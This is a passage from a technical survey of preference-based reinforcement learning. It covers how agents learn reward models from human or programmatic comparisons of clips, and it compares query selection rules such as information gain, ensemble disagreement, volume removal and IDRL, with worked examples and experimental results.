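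Wirth and colleagues tested the method on a grid world, a bicycle, a pendulum and an acrobot (a two-link arm that must swing its tip up to a target height). On the grid world, it did better than the 2014 method from Akrour's group. On the acrobot, its median return after 15 rounds was −211, against −385 for an earlier preference-based method. A simple way of fitting the reward, which took under a tenth of a second, did well on all four tasks. Sampling many plausible reward functions took between 80 and 150 seconds and rarely helped.

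They concluded that random exploration may be enough if the policy changes slowly, without elaborate rules for seeking out new behaviour. Their acrobot experiment limits that conclusion. A random policy seldom reaches the target within the 500 steps allowed, so most pairs of early runs give the expert nothing to choose between. The team made sure that every run of the experiment found a usable comparison within three rounds, which is help a real robot would not have.

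### Deep networks and human contractors

Christiano and colleagues kept this basic scheme but replaced its small reward functions with deep networks and its simulated experts, in some experiments, with people. They split the loop into three processes that run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, stores its trajectories and improves its policy under the latest reward model.
2. A second process cuts pairs of clips from those trajectories and sends them to a person.
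3. A third fits the reward model to the answers and passes the new version back to the agent.

For the policy itself, the team used standard algorithms, trust region policy optimisation on the robots and advantage actor-critic on the games.

The team also removed clues about the goal from the environments. In a walking task, an episode usually ends when the robot falls, so the agent can infer that falling matters. The team replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the answers. On Atari, they blacked out the score.

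On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human answers nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 answers from a program, they did slightly better. The team attributes this to the learned reward also crediting behaviour that usually comes just before a reward, which makes the goal easier to find. On a four-legged robot, the contractors' answers worked better than the program's because the contractors were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. Training on learned rewards was less stable, and each result with human answers comes from a single run. For two of the tasks, a member of the team answered the questions instead of a contractor.

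**Atari games.** With 5,500 human answers per game, the agents learned a good deal on most of the seven games, but the results were mixed. Tests in which a program answered instead of people show most clearly what the method could do. With 3,300 of the program's answers, the agent matched or came close to true-reward training on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert it came close but learned more slowly. It never matched true-reward training on Space Invaders or Breakout, although it often cleared the first level of Space Invaders.

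For goals without an existing score, team members answered the questions themselves. Besides the backflip, they trained a two-legged runner to move forward on one leg, with 800 answers in under an hour. With about 1,300 answers, an agent playing Enduro learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. It managed this for much of each episode but had trouble when the scenery changed.

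A typical Atari run lasted 50 million steps, of which the expert saw about 275,000, or 0.55%. An experiment with 5,000 answers took about five hours of labour, worth about $36 at the US minimum wage, and a day of computing, which cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues argued that further savings on answers would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost nearly as much as labour. That holds for contractors on the minimum wage, but labour would again be the main cost if a surgeon or an engineer had to answer.

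### What to show first

Christiano and colleagues began with clips from an untrained, random policy. This stage supplied a quarter of the comparisons on the simulated robots and 500 of the 5,500 on Atari. Random behaviour needs no preparation, and it was varied enough for most of their tasks. But a random policy often produces only twitching, which is hard to judge and covers few situations.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, let the agent explore before anyone answers a question. During this phase it earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

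$$r_{\text{explore}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the k-th nearest state in its stored experience. If the delivery robot reaches a spot 2 metres from that neighbour, it earns 0.69. At half a metre it earns −0.69. The robot therefore spreads out over the building, and the manager's first clips show it moving about in many places instead of jittering on the spot. Exploration lasted 10,000 steps in the experiments. It improved the final result on a four-legged walking task, and it also helped an older method on two of three walking tasks.

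This kind of exploration doesn't take into account what the expert cares about. In a building with a thousand rooms, the robot could visit new ones all night without ever picking up a parcel. A person who can perform the task, even imperfectly, can lead the learner to the relevant part of the environment. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to imitate a person's play, asked for comparisons of the agent's behavior, and then ran the loop as usual.

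The experiments added demonstrations to comparisons on nine Atari games, mostly with a program as the expert. Demonstrations helped greatly on four of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to carry out a long series of exact moves before scoring anything, and comparisons alone led to no progress. With about 20 minutes of demonstrations, the agent scored about 3,000, still less than a tenth of the demonstrator's score. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, and a single demonstrated episode often gave much of the benefit.

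Demonstrations can also hurt performance. In Enduro, where the demonstrator averaged 641 points, an agent trained on comparisons alone scored about 1,600, while one that also had to stay close to the demonstrations scored about 1,200. In Private Eye, adding comparisons to imitation badly hurt performance unless the learner also used the demonstrations as evidence about the reward. To do this, it paired clips of its early play with clips of the demonstrator's play and labeled the demonstrator's as better, which added 1,000 comparisons without further human labeling. The same method hurt performance in Breakout, where the demonstrator played badly.

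Demonstrations are therefore the best way to start on tasks with long, exact sequences, provided the demonstrator is competent. If nobody can demonstrate the task, a short exploration phase takes few resources and seems a better default than random behaviour.

### Spreading the questions over training

Early answers keep the agent from practising the wrong thing, and later ones cover behaviour that didn't exist at the start. Most designers ask often at first and then less and less. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues asked at a rate roughly proportional to

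$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

after T steps of training. The rate halves by 5 million steps and falls to a tenth by 45 million. Ibarz and colleagues used the same formula to spread 6,300 answers over 50 million steps, after an initial batch of 500. Half of the 6,300 would arrive within the first 12 million steps.

A poor reward model can do lasting harm in the first minutes of training, because the policy may settle into behaviour that later rewards fail to change. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues therefore trained the reward model on the initial answers for 200 passes before the agent began to learn. They also fitted the model only to the latest 3,000 answers. If they had used every answer, a few dozen about new behaviour would have had little influence among thousands of old ones. However, the model may then forget what it learned from the discarded answers.

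Real people upset these schedules. One contractor departed from the planned pace on a hopping-robot task, and the agent's progress became irregular.

### Old experience and new rewards

Each time the expert answers, the reward model changes, and the rewards that the agent earned under the old model go out of date. Suppose the robot has many records of dashing 4 metres with one bump. It stored half of them when its estimate of c was 0.5, with a return of 3.5 each, and the other half after the estimate had risen to 3, with a return of 1 each. The average return is 2.25, so the dash still looks better than the 2-metre crawl, which earns 2. Under the current estimate, the dash is only half as good as the crawl.

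*On-policy* algorithms avoid the problem by learning only from the current policy's latest behaviour and then discarding it. Christiano and colleagues chose such algorithms for this reason. But the agent then needs a lot of practice, and a new reward model can't affect the policy until the agent has gathered new experience. *Off-policy* algorithms store past experience and reuse it, so they need less new experience, but the stored rewards can become outdated when the reward model changes.

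PEBBLE uses an off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic, and recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. In the example, all the dashes now have a return of 1, and the robot can learn to prefer the crawl without any more driving. Recalculating takes little computation because the reward model only has to score states and actions already on record.

Relabelling stored experience predates PEBBLE. Wirth and colleagues recomputed the rewards of all their stored steps in 2016, and Ibarz and colleagues computed rewards afresh each time the agent drew a batch from its memory. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues combined relabelling with exploration and a modern algorithm, and measured its effect. On the four-legged walking task, relabelling alone improved performance substantially, and adding exploration improved it further.

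With 1,400 answers from a program, PEBBLE matched the same algorithm trained on the true reward on three walking and running tasks. A reimplementation of the 2017 method, given at least as many answers, did worse than its own algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched true-reward training on six robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door. The gap between PEBBLE and the older method reflects several changes, and the test that separates their effects covers only one task.

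Team members then answered the questions themselves and taught the one-legged robot a backflip with 50 answers, where Christiano's team had used 900. They also taught the four-legged robot to wave a chosen leg with 200 answers, and a two-legged robot to walk on both legs with another 200. A two-legged robot trained with the benchmark's formula had hopped on one leg and still got a perfect score. As with the first backflip, nobody outside the team judged the results, so the drop from 900 to 50 is only a rough sign of progress.

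Reusing experience doesn't always win. Ibarz and colleagues set their off-policy agent, without demonstrations, beside the on-policy agent of 2017:

| Game | Off-policy, 6,800 answers | On-policy, 5,500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 |

A program gave the answers in both cases, and the reward models were similar, so much of the difference must come from how well each algorithm suits each game. A comparison between a new way of asking questions and an old one should use the same reinforcement-learning algorithm for both.

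### How greedily to optimise

After a handful of answers, the reward model is mostly guesswork. A policy that only maximizes the predicted reward will soon do the same thing every time. If the robot always turns left at a junction, the next batch of clips contains no right turns, and the manager can't correct the low reward the model predicts for them.

Wirth and colleagues limit how far the policy can move in one round. Their update is

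$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\eta}$$

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s. The designer sets a limit ε on the KL divergence between the new and old policies, and the algorithm works out the η that respects it. Suppose the robot turns left half the time and now estimates that left is worth 1 more than right. With η = 1, it will turn left 73% of the time, at a divergence of 0.11. With η = 0.5, it will turn left 88% of the time, at a divergence of 0.33. If ε is 0.11, the robot must stop at 73% for this round, and about a quarter of its next visits to the junction will still show the manager a right turn.

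The right limit depends on how reliable the reward model is, so a fixed ε is a compromise. Wirth and colleagues proposed raising ε as the learner becomes more confident, but they left this to later work and tuned it by hand.

Other methods give the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. Christiano and colleagues found that, with the standard settings, their robots could explore too little when the reward kept changing, so they added a small bonus for variety in the agent's actions. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm in PEBBLE, has such a bonus built in. A bonus is simpler to add than a hard limit, but its effect depends on the size of the rewards, which comparisons don't determine. The same bonus could therefore outweigh the reward in one round and have little effect in the next, which is partly why Christiano's team rescaled the learned rewards to a constant spread.

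### How long a round should last

Short rounds make the best use of each answer, because the next question can depend on it. Wirth and colleagues asked one question after every ten trajectories. This suits a simulated expert, which answers instantly, but a human expert would spend most of the day waiting for the next clip.

Longer rounds let the expert answer a batch at one sitting. Ibarz and colleagues kept the reward model fixed for 100,000 steps at a time and ran 500 such rounds, averaging about 13 new answers each. When people answered instead of the program, their answers came in about every six hours, or every 12 rounds, during which the agent took another 1.2 million steps. Despite the delay, human answers worked about as well as the program's in most of the games. Where they worked clearly worse, the researchers found other causes, such as people making mistakes or rewarding something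 other than the score.

Christiano and colleagues ran policy training, expert queries and reward fitting at the same time instead of in fixed rounds. The agent can therefore keep training without waiting for new comparisons, but its reward can change at any moment, which makes a run harder to repeat and debug.

These experiments differ in too many other ways to show how long reinforcement learning should ideally run between queries. A sensible limit is when the policy starts to behave in ways that the reward model's training comparisons don't cover. Weekly batches of queries are too infrequent if a robot's behavior changes within an hour, but hourly batches would be mostly repetitive for a robot that barely changes in a day.

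### Planning ahead and keeping several candidates

On a real robot, trial and error can break things. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, let the learner do most of its trying in imagination. The robot first explores and trains a network, the *dynamics model*, to predict the next state from the current state and action. It can then choose actions as follows:

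1. It draws many random sequences of actions and predicts where each would lead.
2. It scores the predicted trajectories with the current reward model.
3. It keeps the best few sequences and draws new ones close to them, and repeats this several times.
4. It carries out the first action of the resulting plan, observes the new state, and plans again.

The learner also asks the expert to compare imagined trajectories, so the manager can reject a short cut down the staircase without the robot ever trying it. Trajectories from the last pass of planning are all similar, so the learner also keeps some from earlier passes to give the expert distinct options. Changes to the reward model take effect immediately because the planner scores every new plan with the latest version. A second user with different preferences can use the same dynamics model, since the building hasn't changed.

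The dynamics model can also generate comparisons without an expert. Liu and colleagues train a rough policy on a few imperfect demonstrations, run it in the model with varying amounts of random error, and assume that the runs with more error are worse. They use these automatic comparisons to begin training the reward model before asking the expert any questions.

The team reports that their method needs far fewer interactions with the environment than preference learning without a dynamics model, and that it extends to tasks in which the robot receives only camera images. Training the dynamics model may itself take a lot of data, which is worthwhile mainly when several users share the model. The model also adds a source of error. If it wrongly predicts that the robot fits between two desks, the manager may approve a clip of something that can't happen. The planner also looks only a limited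 number of steps ahead, so it can miss later rewards.

Another variation is to keep several policies instead of one. The maze robot's evolution strategy did this on a small scale with its seven variants, and the policy-ranking method of Busa-Fekete's group did it on a larger one. Once a policy has converged, its clips look much alike, and an expert's choice between them carries little information. Policies that behave differently give the expert clearer contrasts. Each policy needs its own training, however, so the approach makes most sense when simulations are easy to run and the expert's time is scarce.

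### The loop for language models

For a language model, a reply takes the place of a trajectory. The learner draws a prompt, has the language model write two or more replies, and asks the expert which they prefer. It then fits the reward model to the expert's answers. In the reinforcement-learning phase, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The updated language model can then write the replies for the next round of questions.

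With language models, the problem of what to show the expert first mostly disappears. A model trained on much of the internet already writes readable text, and developers usually train it further on example replies before asking for comparisons, much as Ibarz and colleagues start from demonstrations. There is also no environment to explore when the episode ends with the reply.

Greedy optimization of the reward model's score is the bigger danger, because the language model can produce an enormous variety of text and the reward model was trained on only a small fraction of it. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty from the derivation of DPO, which subtracts $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each reply's score. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a reply that scores 2 and is 3 times as likely under the new model as under the reference model counts for 1.45, while one that scores 2.3 but is 20 times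 as likely counts for only 0.8. The limit in Wirth and colleagues' method applies to each round separately, so the policy can change a great deal over many rounds. The KL penalty always measures the distance from the same reference model, which keeps the replies closer to text that people have judged but also restricts how much the model can improve.

Rounds tend to be few and large because gathering thousands of human judgements takes days or weeks. An AI judge answers within seconds, which makes short rounds practical, but the model then trains on the judge's preferences instead of a person's.

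## Choosing the next question

The learner can make 499,500 pairs from 1,000 clips of the delivery robot, but the office manager may have time to judge only 50. The simplest *query selection rule* is random choice, which gives each of N candidate pairs a probability of 1/N. It takes almost no computation, and it works even when the learner's estimates are badly wrong. Most other rules score the candidates and choose the highest-scoring pair. They are worth using only if they save the expert enough comparisons to justify the extra computation.

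### How much an answer can teach

*Information gain* is the average amount by which an answer reduces the learner's uncertainty, in bits. The uncertainty of a two-way answer is its entropy,

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The information gain of a query q is

$$I(q) = h\big(\mathbb{E}[p]\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[h(p)\big]$$

where p is the probability that the expert picks the first clip. This probability depends on the reward function, and 𝔼 averages over the reward functions that the learner considers possible. Nadagouda and colleagues show that a good query has to do well on both terms. The learner should be unable to predict the answer, but the expert should find it easy.

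Suppose again that the penalty for a bump, c, is equally likely to be 0.5, 2 or 5, which is 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The learner could show the manager clip A (4 metres, one bump) and clip B (2 metres, no bump). The manager picks A with probability 0.82, 0.50 or 0.05, depending on c. These probabilities average 0.455, so the answer has an entropy of 0.99 bits. If the learner knew c, the entropy would be 0.69, 1 or 0.28 bits, with an average of 0.65. The information gain is therefore 0.99 − 0.65 = 0.34 bits.

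Now take two clips without bumps, one of 4 metres and one of 2. The manager picks the longer one with probability 0.88 whatever c is, so both terms are 0.53 bits and the gain is zero. The gain is also zero if the learner shows clip A next to an exact copy of itself. The manager can only guess, so the answer is as hard to predict as possible, but its entropy is 1 bit whether or not the learner knows c. Uncertainty about the answer is therefore the wrong criterion for choosing questions, because a learner that used it could keep showing the manager identical clips and learn nothing about c.

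Choosing at random among these three pairs would yield 0.11 bits per question on average, a third of what the best pair yields. The advantage over random choice depends on how many of the candidate pairs are useless. If all three were as good as A against B, random choice would do just as well.

Exaggerating the contrast also helps, at least in theory. If the clips are four times as long, with 16 metres and four bumps against 8 metres and none, the gain rises to 0.66 bits, because the Bradley–Terry model treats larger differences as easier to judge. But the manager has to watch four times as much footage for about twice the information. Christiano and colleagues likewise found that longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame.

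### Disagreement, belief change and volume removal

Christiano and colleagues chose their queries by *ensemble disagreement*. Each of m reward networks predicts the expert's answer, and the score of a pair is the variance of the predictions:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} (p_k - \bar p)^2$$

They used three networks, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and sent the expert the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. If the three networks put c at 0.5, 2 and 5, their predictions for A against B are 0.82, 0.50 and 0.05, with a variance of 0.10. Their predictions for each of the other two pairs agree, so the variance is zero and the rule doesn't select the pair with the copied clip. But if all three networks make the same mistake about a pair, their predictions won't differ and the expert won't be asked about it. The team called the rule a crude approximation.

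Wilson and colleagues proposed two rules for a learner that samples plausible policies instead of fitting a reward. In *query by disagreement*, the learner draws a starting state and two policies, and estimates how far apart their runs from that state would be. If the distance exceeds a threshold t, it asks the expert to compare the two runs; otherwise, it draws again. The threshold is set so that Φ(t/σ) = 0.95, which means an expert whose target was one of the two policies would recognise that policy's run about 95% of the time.

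Their other rule, *expected belief change*, compares a set of candidate queries by how much the answer would shift the learner's beliefs:

$$\sum_{y} P(y \mid q, D) \int \big| P(\theta \mid D) - P(\theta \mid D, y) \big| \, d\theta$$

where D is the set of answers so far, y is the new answer and θ stands for the unknown parameters. For A against B, a vote for B moves the beliefs about c from a third each to 0.11, 0.31 and 0.58. The three changes add up to 0.50. A vote for A moves them to 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03, a total change of 0.60. Weighted by the probability of each vote, the score is 0.54.

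*Volume removal* takes a different view of the same update. The learner gives each possible reward function a weight and multiplies it by the probability of the expert's answer, without rescaling the weights to add to 1. Every answer then removes some of the total weight, or volume. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, look for the query that removes the most even if the less helpful answer comes back:

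$$\max_{q}\ \min\Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[1 - P(A \succ B \mid w)\big],\ \mathbb{E}\big[1 - P(B \succ A \mid w)\big] \Big\}$$

where w stands for the weights that the expert puts on features such as distance and bumps. For A against B, a vote for A removes 0.545 of the volume and a vote for B removes 0.455, so the score is 0.455. For the clip and its copy, either vote halves the weight of every value of c. That removes 0.5 of the volume but leaves the learner's beliefs exactly as they were.

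| Rule | A against B | 4 m against 2 m, no bumps | A against its copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected belief change | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Volume removal | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Information gain, in bits | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, volume removal is equivalent to choosing the pair whose answer is least predictable, so two identical options get the highest score even though comparing them is useless. A designer can forbid exact copies, but near-copies score almost as well. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) report in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* that volume removal often got stuck when they tried it, as an earlier study had also found. Information gain takes more computation but is the safer choice.

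### Learning only what affects the policy

Information gain gives equal weight to everything the learner could find out about the reward function, including details that don't affect which policy is best. Once the learner has narrowed c down to 0.5 or 1.5, the 4-metre dash beats the 2-metre crawl at both values. But comparing A with B still has an information gain of 0.03 bits, so the learner could keep asking for a long time.

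One remedy is to score each query by its *value of information*, which is how much the answer would improve the robot's expected return. If the penalty c is equally likely to be 0.5, 2 or 5, its average is 2.5. The dash is then worth 1.5 on average and the crawl 2, so the robot should crawl. A vote for B would not change that, but a vote for A would lower the average penalty to 1.2 and make the dash worth 2.8. A vote for A has a probability of 0.455, so asking raises the expected return from 2 to 2.36. If c can only be 0.5 or 1.5, the value of asking is zero, because the robot should dash in both cases. Christiano and colleagues thought that the value of information would be the ideal basis for choosing queries, but left it to later work. It is difficult to compute because the learner has to find the best policy again after each possible answer to each candidate query.

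*Maximum regret*, which Wilde and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs one optimisation per candidate reward function instead. In the version that Lindner and colleagues tested, the learner looks for two plausible reward functions whose best policies do badly under each other:

$$P(r_i)\,P(r_j)\,\Big[\big(G_i(\pi_i) - G_i(\pi_j)\big) + \big(G_j(\pi_j) - G_j(\pi_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the best policy for reward function $r_i$, and $G_i(\pi)$ is the return of policy π under $r_i$. The best policy is to dash if c = 0.5 and to crawl if c = 5. Crawling returns 1.5 less than dashing if c is 0.5, and dashing returns 3 less than crawling if c is 5, so the score is (1/9) × 4.5 = 0.5. The learner then asks the manager to compare a dash with a crawl. The score is zero for two values of c that both favour the dash.

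This rule can only compare full runs of policies that would be best under some reward function. The most useful question may be about something smaller than a full run, or about behaviour that no good policy would show. Lindner and colleagues' own method, *information directed reward learning* (IDRL), chooses questions that help tell policies apart, but the questions don't have to compare runs of those policies.

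The IDRL paper illustrates its argument with a robot that collects food on a small grid and has only four moves. The robot doesn't know how much its user likes cherries, pears, apples and corn. Two routes could turn out to be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so they differ only in whether the robot gets the apple or the corn. A learner that wants an accurate reward function asks about all four foods. IDRL asks only about the apple and the corn, which halves the number of questions.

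The method repeats these steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the current beliefs and find the best policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. Among the candidates, find the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain:
$$\pi_1, \pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi, \pi'} H\big(G(\pi) - G(\pi')\big)$$
3. Ask the query whose answer y tells the learner most about that difference:
$$q^* = \arg\max_{q} I\big(G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2);\, y\big)$$
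4. Update the beliefs with the answer, and from time to time draw new candidates.

H is the entropy of the learner's beliefs. If the beliefs follow a normal distribution, the steps reduce to comparing variances. Suppose the foods' values are independent, each with a variance of 1. The difference between the two routes is the value of the apple minus the value of the corn. This difference has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple cuts that variance to 1. An exact rating of the cherry makes both returns more certain but leaves the variance of the difference at 2, so its score under IDRL is zero.

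Lindner and colleagues also considered asking directly which policy is best. They rejected this because the learner would have to track a probability for every possible policy and could waste questions choosing between two policies with almost the same return.

### How well IDRL works

Lindner and colleagues first tested IDRL on 10-by-10 grids with randomly placed walls and 20 objects of ten kinds. The learner could ask for a square's reward or which of two squares was better. With few queries, IDRL found better policies than choosing queries at random, by information gain about the reward, or by which answer would change the policy most, partly because it ignored objects that the robot couldn't reach. Across these grids and two other small test problems, IDRL's policies were better even though its reward model was usually less accurate over the whole environment than those of the other methods.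 This strongly supports the argument that accuracy everywhere is the wrong goal.

The advantage was small in a simple driving simulation, where the reward had only a few features. It was much larger in a corridor where a simulated robot had to move to a certain point and stop. After a program had rated 20 clips, the policies fell short of the best one by these amounts:

| Query selection rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
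|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |

IDRL first asked about clips near the robot's starting position, then about clips farther along the corridor as the policy improved. The other methods spread their questions over the whole corridor. Choosing questions by information gain about the reward did no better here than choosing at random, so a principled score doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. But the program gave ratings rather than comparisons, and the candidate clips came from a fixed exploration policy that moved along the whole corridor. A learner that collects new clips as its policy changes would already avoid some of the irrelevant ones.

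The test most similar to the loop in the previous section used deep networks, three candidate policies and 1,400 comparisons on eight standard simulated-robot tasks in MuJoCo. IDRL learned faster than random choice on average, with a clear advantage on a hopping robot. It did about as well as the other methods on a two-legged walker. It did worse than random choice on a few tasks, including the running robot HalfCheetah, even though the team had tuned IDRL's settings on HalfCheetah.

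Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of the variation comes from which clips are available to ask about. IDRL usually did better when it could also choose from clips of its candidate policies, but on the swimming task it did better without them. Because these extra policies must be trained, a run took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20 for the other methods. The extra time is worthwhile if a surgeon answers the questions, but not if a program does.

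IDRL's narrow choice of questions also has a drawback if the environment later changes. If builders close the main corridor, the robot may need information about places the learner never asked about, because no plausible route went there. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be the best way to learn a reward function for use in other environments.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer state what the reward function is for. The designer supplies a measure f of how well two reward functions agree, for instance whether they rank a set of trajectories in the same way. The learner then asks

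$$q^* = \arg\max_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{w, w' \mid y}\big[f(R_w, R_{w'})\big]\Big]$$

For each possible answer y to a query, the learner draws two reward functions from the posterior it would have after that answer and measures how well they agree. It chooses the query with the highest expected agreement. Two reward functions that differ only in ways that don't matter to f already agree, so the learner doesn't choose queries to distinguish them.

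The trajectories in f can come from the place where the robot will work, even if the expert judges clips from somewhere else. For example, a designer could collect answers in a simulator and choose the questions for their relevance to the real building. Ellis and colleagues report at best an 85% improvement over existing methods in learning rewards that transfer to a new setting. The approach requires the designer to know roughly what the new setting will look like.

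### Building questions and asking in batches

A learner with a simulator can build a question from scratch instead of picking a pair of existing clips. The one-at-a-time method that Bıyık and Sadigh started from uses an optimiser to search for the starting state and two action sequences whose comparison removes the most volume. The search took between 79 and 189 seconds per question on their five tasks, so a person who needs five seconds to answer would spend nearly all of the session waiting.

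They therefore prepared 500,000 random pairs in advance and chose ten questions at a time. This cut the average time to between 4 and 6 seconds per question. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of batching, because only the batches used pairs prepared in advance. A batch also lets several people answer at once, but the learner must choose all ten questions before seeing any answers.

A batch made up of the ten highest-scoring pairs often contains pairs that are almost the same. In the delivery example, one answer about A against B gives 0.34 bits. Two independent answers to the same question give 0.56 bits, not 0.68, because the second partly repeats the first. The second answer guards against a slip by the manager, but a different question would usually add more information.

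Bıyık and Sadigh compared four ways to fill a batch. All of them start from high-scoring pairs, 200 for a batch of ten:

- *Greedy selection* simply takes the top ten.
- *Medoid selection* sorts the 200 into ten clusters and takes the most central pair of each.
- *Boundary medoid selection* does the same but uses only pairs on the outer edge of the 200, which lie further apart.
- *Successive elimination* finds the two most similar pairs, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten are left.

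On a simple test system with noisy answers, choosing one question at a time needed the fewest answers. Successive elimination came next on average, and greedy selection was the worst of the four, though still better than random choice. The one-at-a-time method did poorly on two of the other tasks, a lunar lander and a ball-throwing robot. Bıyık and Sadigh think its optimiser may have returned mediocre questions, a risk that the prepared pool avoids.

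Ten people also tried successive elimination, each answering 150 questions about driving and 150 about throwing. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible steering at a fixed speed, and about 100 for throwing. The learner also picked up individual tastes, including those of a driver who preferred a collision to leaving the road. The study shows that the method works with people, but it had no comparison group with random questions, so it doesn't show how many answers the method saves.

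Nadagouda and colleagues construct questions much faster by deriving most of the solution mathematically. Their answer model, described earlier, assumes that the expert has an ideal point in a space of features. If the learner's beliefs about that point follow a normal distribution, the best pair is centred on the current estimate, with the two options on opposite sides along the direction of greatest uncertainty. A one-dimensional search then finds the distance between them. If the learner estimates the manager's ideal speed at 1.1 metres per second, give or take 0.2, it might ask the manager to compare 0.9 with 1.3.

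Often the ideal pair doesn't exist, and the learner can't easily write two summaries that sit at exact points in a 128-dimensional space. Nadagouda and colleagues therefore shortlist existing pairs that resemble the ideal pair as a whole, and compute the information gain only for those. If they took the existing summary nearest to each point separately, the two summaries might differ in another respect from the one being tested. On one person's preferences between Reddit summaries, shortlisting predicted the answers about as well as scoring every pair and took much less time.

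They also tuned the controller of a simulated wheeled robot, where any setting is possible and the learner can use the ideal pair directly. Building the questions gave the lowest tracking error in every experiment. Picking the best pair from a random pool was sometimes just as good, and always better than asking random questions. Building questions therefore mainly saves computation, and it also reduces the number of answers needed by a smaller, less consistent amount.

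### When choosing beats chance

In experiments by Wilson and colleagues, the benefit of choosing queries ranged from almost none to very large. On Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, 50 queries chosen by expected belief change did as well as more than 500 random ones. Choosing queries also helped a great deal on Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task. In both tasks, many different policies behave almost identically, so the two clips in a random query were often hard for the expert to tell apart, and later queries resembled earlier ones.

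Choosing queries made little difference on the other two tasks. On Acrobot, the learner found the target policy with random queries after only about 25 answers. In bicycle balancing, the nearly balanced starting positions made good and bad riding easy to tell apart, and good policies weren't rare. These results fit the three-pair example, which implies that choosing queries helps when most of the available pairs are useless.

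The comparison overstates what the scoring rules achieve. Wilson and colleagues drew the random queries from policies based on the learner's initial beliefs, whereas both selection rules used policies based on beliefs updated after each answer. A fairer test would draw the random queries from the updated beliefs too. Some of the tenfold saving on Mountain Car probably comes from showing newer and more plausible behaviour, which a loop that draws queries from updated beliefs does even without a scoring rule. Expected belief change also took about ten times as much computation as query by disagreement, for slightly better results on three of the four tasks.

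Christiano and colleagues tested their selection method by replacing ensemble disagreement with random choice and leaving the rest of their loop unchanged. They used 700 answers from a program on each robot task and 5,500 on each Atari game. On some tasks, the agent performed worse when queries were chosen by disagreement. The researchers don't establish why. One possible cause is that the rule doesn't require the top-scoring pairs to differ from one another, so a batch may contain near-copies. Another is that networks tend to disagree most about strange behaviour, which a better policy would soon stop producing.

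More recent results are mixed as well. In Zhou and Biyik's tests, as mentioned earlier, information gain helped the ensemble but not PreferenceEKF.

*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) reports a large benefit from showing people pairs they can tell apart. After every ten queries, the method trains a new walking policy from scratch, and later queries pair its runs with those of earlier policies. A second network, trained on the replies in which the expert couldn't decide, predicts which pairs will get a clear answer. The method favours those pairs, and each new policy also earns a reward for being easy to distinguish from the old ones.

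To make their simulated expert realistic, the team asked five people to judge 105 pairs of clips of a four-legged robot. When the two clips were almost equally close to the target posture, people could not choose between them about 60% of the time, but they always could when the difference was large. The simulated expert therefore declined to choose whenever the difference fell below a threshold. At the strictest of the three thresholds in the main comparison, DAPPER needed the fewest queries, and a version without the extra reward needed more than three times as many. Methods that took both clips from a single policy failed to learn the posture within 2,000 queries.

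DAPPER changes both the robot's behaviour and the queries, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of query selection. The standard method did worse even when the simulated expert could judge every pair, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from more varied behaviour. This finding and Lindner and colleagues' doubts about their candidate clips are reasons to improve the pool of clips before refining the rule that picks from it.

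A designer can run a small test to see whether a selection rule is likely to help. The expert judges a few dozen pairs drawn at random from the policy's current behaviour, and the designer counts how many the expert can't decide and how many the model already predicts with confidence. If both counts are low, random selection wastes few answers, so a better rule would help little.

### Choosing replies from language models

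For a language model, the learner usually has a fixed list of prompts and must choose two replies to each. In ActiveUltraFeedback, Melikidze and colleagues compared nine rules for choosing them. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models wrote replies, and an ensemble predicted each reply's score and the uncertainty of that score. The rule then picked two replies, and an AI judge assessed them. The team used the resulting pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

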